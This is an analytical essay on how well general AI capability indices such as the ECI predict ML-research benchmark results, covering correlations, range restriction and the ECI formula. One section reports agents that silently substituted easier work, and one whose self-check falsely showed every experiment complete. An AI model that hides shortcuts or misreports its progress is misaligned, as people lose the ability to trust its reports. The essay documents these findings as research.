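Fourteen of the models that Rank and colleagues tested have an ECI score. If a model ran in two scaffolds, the table gives the result from its developer's scaffold.

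| Model | ECI | Rank on ECI | PostTrainBench (%) | Rank on PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.22 | 1 | 20.2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.85 | 2 | 17.8 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.55 | 3 | 23.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.07 | 4 | 21.6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.75 | 5 | 21.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | 6 | 18.1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.41 | 7 | 16.4 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.62 | 8 | 17.1 | 7 |
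| Kimi K2.5 | 148.38 | 9 | 10.3 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.85 | 10 | 9.9 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 146.50 | 11 | 13.9 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.08 | 12 | 7.2 | 14 |
| Qwen3 Max | 144.24 | 13 | 7.4 | 13 |
| GLM-4.7 | 143.84 | 14 | 7.5 | 12 |

The squared rank differences add up to 54, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 54)/(14 × 195) = 0.88. The 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 0.97. That is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent and several are closely related.

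Scaffolds do not seem to explain the agreement. Seven of the models also have a result in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, and for those seven the correlation is 0.89.

Among the top seven models on ECI, however, the correlation is only 0.32. Random orderings would produce a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time. Part of the drop comes from range restriction, which lowers a correlation when the models compared are close in ability. These seven are within three points of one another on ECI, and Epoch AI's confidence interval for each is nine to eleven points wide. PostTrainBench scores are also noisy. The two tests together therefore can't sort these models, and the low correlation doesn't mean that general ability stops mattering at the top.

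The 14 models form 91 pairs. In 78 of them, the model with the higher ECI score also did better on PostTrainBench. In the other 13, the two models were less than four ECI points apart.

| Difference in ECI | Pairs | Higher ECI model did better on PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 points | 40 | 27 (68%) |
| Over 4 points | 51 | 51 (100%) |

Four points is slightly less than the difference between GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The cut-off was chosen after seeing the data, and the pairs overlap, so the record may not be perfect on new models. Still, a large difference in ECI is a reasonable basis for choosing between two models, though a small one is of little use.

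### Engineering

The engineering comparison uses 1GC-7RC, in which agents improve a simple training script on seven standard problems, such as classifying images or forecasting a time series. Kampa and colleagues tested seven models on it, all of which have an ECI score.

| Model | ECI | Average improvement over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.63 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.31 | 30.2% |
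| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.55 | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.41 | 29.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.41 | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.40 | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.38 | 19.0% |

The rank correlation is 0.79. Random orderings of seven models would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in 40. Among the top four models, it is zero, but those four are within about two percentage points of one another, so small changes in the scoring can reorder them.

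The benchmark averages each agent's percentage improvement over a baseline, so tasks with large percentage gains affect the score most. Opus 4.7 doubled the baseline accuracy of 34% on image classification, and this one task accounts for nearly half of its total. It improved on the time-series forecasting baseline by only 2%, so its performance there hardly affects the result.

Ranking the agents on each task and averaging the seven ranks instead puts GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in a tie for first place, moves Opus 4.6 ahead of Sonnet 4.6, and raises the correlation with ECI from 0.79 to 0.95. Neither method is obviously right, and with so few models, the choice between them can change the results as much as any real difference between general and research ability.

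### Replication and open scientific problems

Replication is harder to judge because only two of the models with PaperBench scores given earlier can be paired with ECI values, which is too few to calculate a correlation coefficient. OpenAI's o1 has an ECI of 142.7, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 to 134 (depending on the version). But o1 scored higher on PaperBench in only one of the two scaffolds, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher in the other.

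*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the least structured research test in this group. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, each proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents then tried to do the research and write the paper for 15 such problems. Most of the problems are in physics, chemistry and materials science, and only a few are in machine learning. None of the 135 submissions met every condition.

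The agents still differ in the share of conditions met. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* lists scores on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index for five of the nine agents.

| Model | Index (v4.3.2) | Conditions for a good follow-up met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.6 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.7 | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 44.8 | 44.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.6 | 52.9% |
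| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 51.8% |

The rank correlation is 0.60, and 21 of the 120 possible orderings would give a correlation at least that high. The clearest feature of the table is the gap of nearly 30 points between the top two models and the rest, and the index predicts which models fall on each side. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, which is one reason for caution.

Research tests can also disagree with each other. Four models took part in both SAEScientist-Bench and *Into the Unknown*:

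| Model | SAEScientist-Bench | *Into the Unknown* |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 74.9% |

The correlation between the two research tests is −0.80. With only four models, a correlation of this size in either direction may well be due to chance. But if the two tests really rank models differently, no single general score can predict both rankings.

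### Agreement by kind of research task

| Kind of task | Test | General index | Models | Rank correlation | Chance of a value this high from random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | PostTrainBench | ECI | 14 | 0.88 | Under 0.1% |
| Engineering | 1GC-7RC | ECI | 7 | 0.79 | 2.4% |
| Interpretability | SAEScientist-Bench | Artificial Analysis v4.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Open scientific problems | *Into the Unknown* | Artificial Analysis v4.3.2 | 5 | 0.60 | 18% |
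| Replication | PaperBench | ECI | 2 | Too few models | |

There is good evidence that model rankings on general benchmarks agree with rankings on post-training tests, and fairly good evidence that they agree with rankings on engineering tests, at least when the models range from weak to strong. For interpretability and open scientific problems, the agreement could be strong or almost absent.

The correlations in the column don't reliably show which tasks are more predictable, because they come from different sets of models. The PostTrainBench sample includes three models that achieved nothing, and including such weak models makes a high correlation easier to get. The SAEScientist-Bench comparison includes only models within five index points of one another. Testing whether interpretability is really harder to predict than post-training would require running the same dozen or so models on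 both.

### Why some models rank higher or lower than expected

One possible explanation is that some developers train their models to do well on benchmarks and others train them for long practical work. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, favours this view. It compared the rankings of 11 models and found that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked between three and four places higher on real programming work than on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked about the same on both.

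The research tests do not show such a clear pattern. Sonnet 4.6 ranks two places above its ECI position on 1GC-7RC but one place below it on PostTrainBench. Opus 4.6 does the reverse, ranking two places above its ECI position on PostTrainBench and one below it on 1GC-7RC.

Some differences between the rankings are probably noise. GPT-5.4 is first on ECI but fourth on PostTrainBench, 3.0 points behind Opus 4.6. The function-calling benchmark BFCL accounts for 3.3 points, more than the whole gap, and GPT-5.4's BFCL results had a standard deviation of 39 points between runs. For other differences, the records of the runs suggest a cause.

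#### Stopping early

GPT-5.3 Codex fell the furthest, from second on ECI to sixth on PostTrainBench. Its runs averaged 1 hour and 39 minutes, although it had ten hours. It usually wrote one or two versions of its training script per task, while Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more. Rank and colleagues found that, within each scaffold, agents with longer runs tended to score higher.

On 1GC-7RC, GPT-5.5 used only half of its available time on average. It typically trained two to four small models in parallel, combined them, and ended the session once the combination scored well. Kampa and colleagues suspect that this habit saves tokens. GPT-5.5 still had the best average result on three of the seven tasks, but the habit may have kept it from ranking first overall.

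If that is right, a general test may have measured these models' ability accurately but failed to predict their actual performance. A prompt or scaffold that kept them working might move them up the ranking.

However, more time does not always help. In *Into the Unknown*, which had no time limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest median run (19.5 hours) and was among the weakest agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the shortest (2.9 hours) and was among the best. An agent may run for a long time because it is persistent or because it is stuck.

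#### Misreading measurements

In one SAEScientist-Bench run, Claude Opus 5 had to find a feature for Portuguese. It tested its candidate on a Portuguese sentence and on English and Spanish translations of it. The feature was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway and scored 13.9 overall on the task. Kimi K3 found the experts' feature and scored 95.0.

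GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it looked for a feature that represents clinical symptoms. Its candidate had an activity of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. The agent treated this as negligible in its report and submitted a feature that mostly responds to the format of clinical documents.

In both cases the agent designed the right experiment and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. A GPQA question can test a model's knowledge of what a control is, but not whether the model will detect a failed control many steps into a project.

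Opus 5 can also get this right. When looking for a feature for cats, it found a candidate that was very active on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that it responded to those too, and correctly rejected it because it was detecting the letters "cat". The model has this skill but doesn't apply it reliably, which is one reason the average over 20 tasks is more informative than any single run.

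#### Checking finished work too leniently

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs in detail. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it identified a requirement it had missed and reported the shortfall without fixing it, and in 21, it replaced the required work with something easier without disclosing it.

Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script covered only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the launch script's list of experiments. So the check reported 41 out of 41 complete even though four planned experiments were missing.

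Errors like this could make models rank differently on research than on general tests. Claude Opus 5 scores 52 on the September index and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 48. But 6 of Sol's 15 submissions passed every integrity check (for example, that the paper's numbers match the logs), while none of Opus 5's did.

#### Weak search over ideas

On 1GC-7RC, the agents that launched more training scripts tended to do worse. Qwen 3.6 Plus launched the most, often 20 to 30 per run on the heaviest tasks. In one attempt at predicting molecular properties, it launched 36, all using the same kind of network with different settings. Opus 4.7 typically launched five to eight scripts per task. It tried three to seven different designs and, once the gains shrank, spent its remaining time on the best one.

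Knowledge of machine learning was not the obvious problem. On the language-modelling task, Qwen and the two Kimi models were the only agents to use the newest transformer components, and they finished in the bottom three overall. The other agents took an older design and tuned it carefully, which suited the short time limit better. (All three of the weaker models also ran in OpenCode, so the scaffold may share some of the blame.)

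How much an agent searched also predicted its overall score poorly on SAEScientist-Bench. Across the ten agents, the rank correlation with overall score is −0.21 for the number of different texts written and 0.16 for the number of candidate features tested.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examined search more systematically, running six agent programs on 18 machine learning research tasks, three times each, with 100 experiments per run. All six used the same model, GPT-5.4, and so had the same general score. Any difference in results had to come from the search strategy or from luck.

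The score for a task is the improvement over the baseline as a share of the metric's full range, so raising accuracy from 60% to 80% counts as 0.20. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of ideas and keeps a journal of what it has learned, had the highest average, 0.193. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it helps, averaged 0.192. The other four programs scored well below these two, and AIRA, which has the most theoretically grounded search method, came last.

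To find out why, Zou and colleagues calculated 12 measures of how each run went. For several, they represented each version of the code as a point in space, with similar programs close together. "Reach" is the greatest distance between the starting program and any later version. "Effective dimension" is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. It equals 1 if all the variation is along a single direction and 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten.

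Runs with better final results tended to improve early and move far from the starting point in a consistent direction (low effective dimension). Success was not significantly associated with the number of distinct solution types tried, the number of tokens or the running time.

The finding about early improvement is partly circular, because a run that improves early and keeps its gains will usually also finish well. The finding about variety reverses that of the benchmark's first version, *FML-bench* (2025), which had only eight tasks and reported that more varied exploration went with better results. The two versions measure variety differently, so it is still unclear whether variety helps.

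Some experimental evidence suggests that the right strategy depends on the task. Autoresearch did best on tasks where many small changes help and stalled on tasks where few do. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and explores more widely once progress stops. It beat all six others.

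## Checking that a correlation is more than release date

Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so two tests can rank models in much the same order even if they require different abilities. To interpret a high correlation between a general test and a research test, we need to know how much of it comes from release dates alone.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks from its public collection of results (17 according to one passage of the write-up), chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too.

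*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite. The paper collected published scores for 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and several Qwen3 models, on five general tests and four agent tests. The general tests were MMLU, the reasoning test BBH, the programming test EvalPlus, and the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. The agent tests were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (work on a command line) and two parts of τ²-bench, in which the agent serves simulated shop and airline customers.

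Most of the 20 correlations between a general test and an agent test were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, although it scored below 80 on GSM8K and they scored above 92.

| | Epoch AI | APTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Models | At least 5 for each pair of benchmarks | At most 12, with some scores missing |
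| Release dates | 2019 to 2025 on the widest benchmark | About nine months, from December 2024 |
| Correlation | Rank | Ordinary (Pearson) |
| General tests taken by | The same models as the other tests | Base models, before post-training |
| Result | Median of 0.73 | Mostly negative |

The range of release dates is probably the most important difference. Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Opus 4.5 would beat GPT-2 XL on almost any test. Epoch AI makes the same general point ("models separated by years differ on almost any task") and gives an example of a narrow range, the reading test Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024.

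### How a narrow range lowers a correlation

If a general test and a research test have an ordinary correlation of 0.90 across a wide range of models, the general score accounts for 0.90² = 81% of the variance in research scores. Other factors account for the remaining 19%.

If we keep only a narrower range of models, so that the standard deviation of their general scores is 30% of what it was, the variance due to the general score shrinks to 0.81 × 0.3² = 0.073, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. The other part of the variance stays at 0.19. The general score now accounts for only 0.073/(0.073 + 0.19) = 28% of the variance, and the correlation falls to √0.28, or about 0.53, even though the tests and the models' abilities haven't changed.

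The general formula is

r in narrow sample = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²),

where r is the correlation in the wide sample and u is the share of the spread that remains. At half the spread, 0.90 becomes 0.72, and at a tenth it becomes 0.20.

This reverses a standard correction from personnel selection, which uses the correlation within a narrow range to estimate the correlation across a wider one. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the original version. The correction assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every level. Benchmark scores often don't follow a straight line because they flatten out near 0 and 100%.

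Universities have the same problem with entrance exams, because they see degree results only for the students they admit. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks those students, since the exam may have been very useful for keeping out applicants who would have failed. But someone choosing between this month's best models does need to rank the top group, so the low correlation within that group is the relevant one.

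The formula fits the PostTrainBench comparison quite well. The ordinary correlation with ECI is 0.92 across all 14 models. The standard deviation of ECI is 4.6 points for all 14 and 1.2 points for the top seven, so u is 0.26, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.52 among the top seven. The actual correlation is 0.39, but with only seven models, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

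Range restriction could also explain much of the conflict between Epoch AI and APTBench. Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories is 0.68. If the APTBench models have 30% of the original spread, the formula reduces that to 0.27. (The 30% is a guess, and treating a rank correlation as an ordinary one adds some error.) With 12 models, a true correlation of 0.27 would come out negative about one time in five. The 20 correlations, which are mostly negative, are also not independent evidence, because they all come from the same 12 models. One model that is an unusually good agent given its general scores can lower many of them at once.

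Still, a narrower range only moves a correlation towards zero, so a negative correlation must come from chance or another cause. One possible cause is that Qin and colleagues compared the general scores of base models with the agent scores of the finished models. If one developer put much more agent training into post-training than another, the base model's MMLU score could not reflect it.

### APTBench's remedy

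Another explanation, from Qin and colleagues, is that single-answer questions don't test the planning and reacting that agents need. Base models follow instructions too poorly to work as agents, so the researchers turned recorded agent work into static questions that a base model can answer.

They took successful runs, cut each one off after some step and asked what should come next. In one question about fixing a bug, the right answer is to rerun a script to see whether the bug is gone. The wrong answers are plans from later in the same run, such as checking whether the change affects other tests. Another type of question asks for the exact next command. A third asks for the right way to install a piece of software, and the wrong options have steps missing, added or out of order. There are 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on "deep research", which here means searching the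 web and writing up the findings.

Scores on both sets had a strong positive correlation with SWE-bench Verified. This is encouraging, but the comparison with MMLU is not quite fair because the sample changed along with the questions. Four of the original models dropped out because their base versions are not public. One of them, Qwen3-235B, had the highest MMLU score and a weak result on Terminal-Bench. Removing a model like that could improve the correlation for almost any predictor.

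Some APTBench questions also overlap with the target, SWE-bench Verified. Three of the eight software tasks in APTBench, with 1,575 of the 3,727 questions, use bugs from SWE-bench Lite, and Lite and Verified are both subsets of the same larger benchmark. The deep research questions do not have this overlap, and scores on them also correlated strongly with SWE-bench Verified, so the overlap is unlikely to explain all of the correlation.

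Static questions can also give misleading scores for trivial reasons. GLM-4.5 is among the best agents in the study, but its base model scored exactly 0% at writing the next bug-fixing command, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. A formatting problem seems more likely than a complete lack of skill.

### Removing the date by calculation

If the sample covers several years, a partial correlation can remove the effect of date. Let r_gr be the correlation between the general and research tests, and let r_gd and r_rd be their correlations with release date. Then

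partial r = (r_gr − r_gd × r_rd) / √((1 − r_gd²) × (1 − r_rd²)).

Suppose the two tests have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, and their correlations with release date are 0.90 for the general test and 0.85 for the research test. The numerator is 0.85 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.085 and the denominator is √(0.19 × 0.2775) = 0.230, so the partial correlation is about 0.37.

The partial correlation can also be computed by fitting a straight line that predicts each test's scores from release date, then correlating the errors. It shows whether models that score better than expected for their date on one test also do so on the other, and here the relationship is positive but weak.

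Correlations this high with release date are realistic. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and ability across 757 models.

A partial correlation of 0.37 is statistically significant at the 5% level only with about 30 models, and few research tests have covered that many. Partial correlations are also very sensitive to their inputs. If the two tests in the example correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would fall from 0.37 to 0.15.

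Measurement noise also matters more after the adjustment, because removing the date removes most of the real differences between models but none of the noise. Suppose noise makes up 5% of the variance in the general scores and 10% in the research scores. Without that noise, the partial correlation in the example would be about 0.54.

The 0.85 correlation is as real as the lower one. Models improve over time because developers find better methods and use more computing power, and this may well raise general and research ability together. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same point about benchmark scores, noting that removing the effect of date also removes real progress. The 0.85 figure is the better guide for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model, and 0.37 is better for comparing two models from the same month.

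### What remains in real data

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the effect of release date from 19 models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. Date alone accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in a benchmark's scores. After the adjustment, all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, and their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, a much smaller drop than in the worked example.

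Krakauer also looked within periods, using the first four of those benchmarks.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 |

He thinks the decline may reflect specialisation, since models trained to reason at length appeared in the last period. That is possible, but four models are too few to show it, and some of the benchmarks were close to saturation by then. The 0.90 for the first period is more informative, because it shows that models from a single year can differ widely in ability. On Krakauer's 0-to-100 scale of overall ability, Llama 2 70B scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 58, although GPT-4 came out first. A short period does not guarantee a narrow range of ability, so both are worth checking.

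Zhu's data are more recent and include agent tests. They cover 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor.

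Removing the effect of release date reduced the main factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a drop of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3 points.

When Zhu removed the effect of release date and allowed three factors, GPQA Diamond, a general test, depended almost entirely on one factor, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, an agent test, depended almost entirely on another. This would support Qin and colleagues' view that general and agent tests measure different things. However, under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, the data supported only one factor, and the three factors are strongly related. Zhu treats the split as exploratory.

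The pattern of correlations also seems not to depend on mixing old and new models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) split 53 models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and repeated nine analyses of how benchmarks correlate in each group. Eight results held in both groups, and several were stronger among the newer models. Each group still covers a fair amount of time, so the split reduces the effect of release date but doesn't remove it.

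These studies suggest that release date explains part of the correlations between benchmarks, but not all. None of the studies includes enough tests of machine learning research to show whether this also holds for correlations between benchmarks and those tests.

### Saturated tests

On a saturated test, even a little luck can hide much of a real correlation. With the standard error of about 1.5 points on a GPQA Diamond score of 95%, and a standard deviation of 1 point in the leading models' true scores, luck makes up about 70% of the variance in what they actually score. Even a true correlation of 0.90 would then show up as roughly 0.50. (The models all answer the same 198 questions, so they share some of the luck and the real figure may be a little higher.)

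Saturation probably also contributed to the weak correlations in APTBench. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU, while their SWE-bench Verified scores ranged from around 20 to over 60.

Saturated tests are worth keeping because they can still rank weaker models that all score near zero on the hard ones. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested this by ranking the same models with ten selected benchmarks and then with a much larger pool. They checked each ranking against benchmarks they had left out. The larger pool raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.018 to 0.052. To combine easy and hard tests, they fitted a separate curve to each test, so that a high score on an easy test counted for less than a high score on a hard one.

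### Questions that were in the training data

Many general tests have been public for years, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. If this helps only some developers' models, it adds error to the general test scores and will usually lower their correlation with research ability. The ranking would not change if every model's score rose by the same amount.

Leaked benchmark questions can also raise a correlation. Questions spread across the web over time, so newer models may have been trained on more of them. General scores would then rise with release date even if ability did not improve, and they would correlate with any other test on which newer models do better. Controlling for release date helps with this kind of leak, but not with differences in leakage between developers.

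Leaked questions may have little effect on how models rank. Zhu reports that dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination from the price index in *The Price of Intelligence* left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998). But it shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Leaked questions may therefore distort forecasts of when models will reach some level more than predictions of which model is better.

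A sensible check is to repeat the comparison with a general test whose questions are private or newer than the models. Qin and colleagues tried to limit leaks by taking their installation questions from the code of recent conference papers, but this protects less with each new generation of models.

### Indices that already contain the target

A broad index often correlates better with a research test than any single benchmark does, partly because combining many tests averages out their noise. But the index may also include the research test itself, which would inflate the correlation.

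Epoch AI currently calculates the ECI from 59 benchmarks, including PostTrainBench and METR's time horizons. Any correlation between the ECI and PostTrainBench is therefore partly due to PostTrainBench results being used to calculate the ECI. In its correlation study, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks studied, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, but it notes that strong correlations are expected because all of those benchmarks are inputs to the index.

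How much this matters depends on how many other results the index has for each model. If an index is the plain average of 20 standardised test scores, 19 of the tests correlate with one another at 0.7, and the twentieth is a research test uncorrelated with the others, the research test will still correlate with the index at about 0.06. With only four tests, the minimum for an ECI score, that correlation rises to about 0.35. The ECI is not a plain average, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but the problem is probably small for well-known models with dozens of results and could be serious for lesser-known models with only a few.

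The remedy is to recalculate the index without the target benchmark, and preferably without similar benchmarks. An index that leaves out PostTrainBench but keeps another test of how well agents train models would still be a poor basis for claims about what general knowledge tests predict.

### A procedure, tried on PostTrainBench

Each of these checks applies to the comparison between ECI and PostTrainBench.

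1. **Use models from the same period.** The 14 models came out between September 2025 and March 2026, so this is already a fairly narrow window. Their abilities still vary widely, which is why the correlation can be high.

2. **Match the effort settings.** The ECI takes each model's best score on a benchmark across all settings, so the research result should come from a high setting too. For GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, the comparison uses the high-effort score. Each model should also appear only once, because three settings of one model are not three independent models.

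3. **Remove the date.** Within this window, release date has a correlation of only about 0.6 with either score. Taking it out lowers the ordinary correlation between them from 0.92 to about 0.87. Release date therefore explains very little of the agreement.

4. **Take the target out of the predictor.** The ECI scores may fail this check, because PostTrainBench is on the current list of inputs. Most of the 14 models are prominent ones with many other results, so the effect is probably small, but only a recalculated index would show how small.

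5. **Report an interval and what it leaves out.** The 95% interval for the partial correlation is roughly 0.6 to 0.96. Like the interval for the rank correlation, it is probably too narrow because some of the models are related, and it also ignores the uncertainty in the ECI scores.

*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company, is a good example of the last step. Across 12 models, the ranking on the benchmark correlated at 0.92 with the ranking on real changes. The paper states that its interval does not cover uncertainty in the benchmark scores, and that leaving out two changes at US banks lowers the correlation to 0.73.

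## Turning many benchmark scores into an ability score

Most of the comparisons above used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An ability score like this averages out luck on individual tests and makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. But a score that summarizes mathematics, coding and science results may not predict how well a model does research. Whether it does depends on why models that are good at one of these subjects tend to be good at the others, and there is still no agreement about the reason.

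### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis is the standard way to summarise a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. It has three steps.

1. Standardise each column. Subtract the benchmark's average score and divide by its standard deviation, so that easy and hard benchmarks count equally.
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. This sum is the first principal component.
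3. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first component, find the one that varies most. This is the second component, and the same step gives the third and the rest.

The weights are always the same for two positively correlated benchmarks. The first component is 0.71 times the sum of the two scores, and the second is 0.71 times their difference. Suppose a model is 1.2 standard deviations above average on GPQA and 0.8 above on a coding test. It gets 0.71 × (1.2 + 0.8) = 1.42 on the first component, which measures its overall level, and 0.71 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.28 on the second, which measures its strength in science relative to coding.

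The share of the variance in the first component shows how well one number can summarise the table. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, then

share of first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

For example, after Krakauer removed the effect of release date, his five benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.71. The formula predicts that the first component explains (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5 = 77% of the variance, which matches the share he reports. Without that adjustment, the first component explained 90%. When people take a set of cognitive tests, it typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in their scores.

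The first component's share of the variance mostly reflects the average correlation between benchmarks, so anything that raises correlations, such as mixing old and new models, raises the share too. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. With an average correlation of 0.5, it would be 60% for five benchmarks and 51% for 39. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

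The method also needs a score for every model on every benchmark, and many scores are usually missing. Krakauer kept only the 19 of his 39 models that had all five scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* instead fills each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models, with the closest weighted most. This keeps more of the data but probably makes the table look a little more regular than it is.

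Observational scaling laws, the forecasting method of Ruan and colleagues, take components like these as their inputs.

### The ECI formula

The ECI avoids the problem of gaps by starting from a formula for a single score:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's ability, or ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

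Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the values for two benchmarks that happen to have the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Take a model with an ECI of 150. On ARC-AGI,

α × (C − D) = 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97,

and σ(0.97) = 1/(1 + 0.38) = 0.72, so the model should score about 72%. The same calculation for WeirdML gives 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

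Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so they have to be estimated from the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the original version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It chose the values that minimized the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values to keep the fit stable. About four fifths of the possible scores were missing, but the fit could still be done because the sum includes only the scores that exist.

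Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that took different ones. In Epoch AI's published data on three mathematics benchmarks, Llama 2 7B has only one score, 17% on GSM8K, a test of school word problems. GPT-5 has no GSM8K score but got 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition-style test. GPT-4 took both, and got 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME. The mock AIME must therefore be far harder than GSM8K, and GPT-5 must be far ahead of Llama 2 7B. Their ECI scores are 98 for Llama 2 7B, 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. A single link like this is weak, because a score of 1% shows that a test is too hard for a model but hardly shows by how much. The full fit combines hundreds of such links.

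The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so an ECI point is defined as one twentieth of the gap between those two models. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points was associated with roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

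The current version uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each ability. The published ECI is the average of that range. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores near 0% or 100% contain much less information. On ARC-AGI, one ECI point corresponds to about 5 percentage points for a model that scores 50%, but only about 1 for a model that scores 95%.

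### Where a single number fails

Principal component analysis produces as many components as the data allow, and the user decides how many to keep. The ECI instead assumes that each model has a single ability. If models differ in more than one way, this appears only as errors in its predicted scores.

The errors are mostly modest. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, though these are fits to known scores rather than predictions made in advance.

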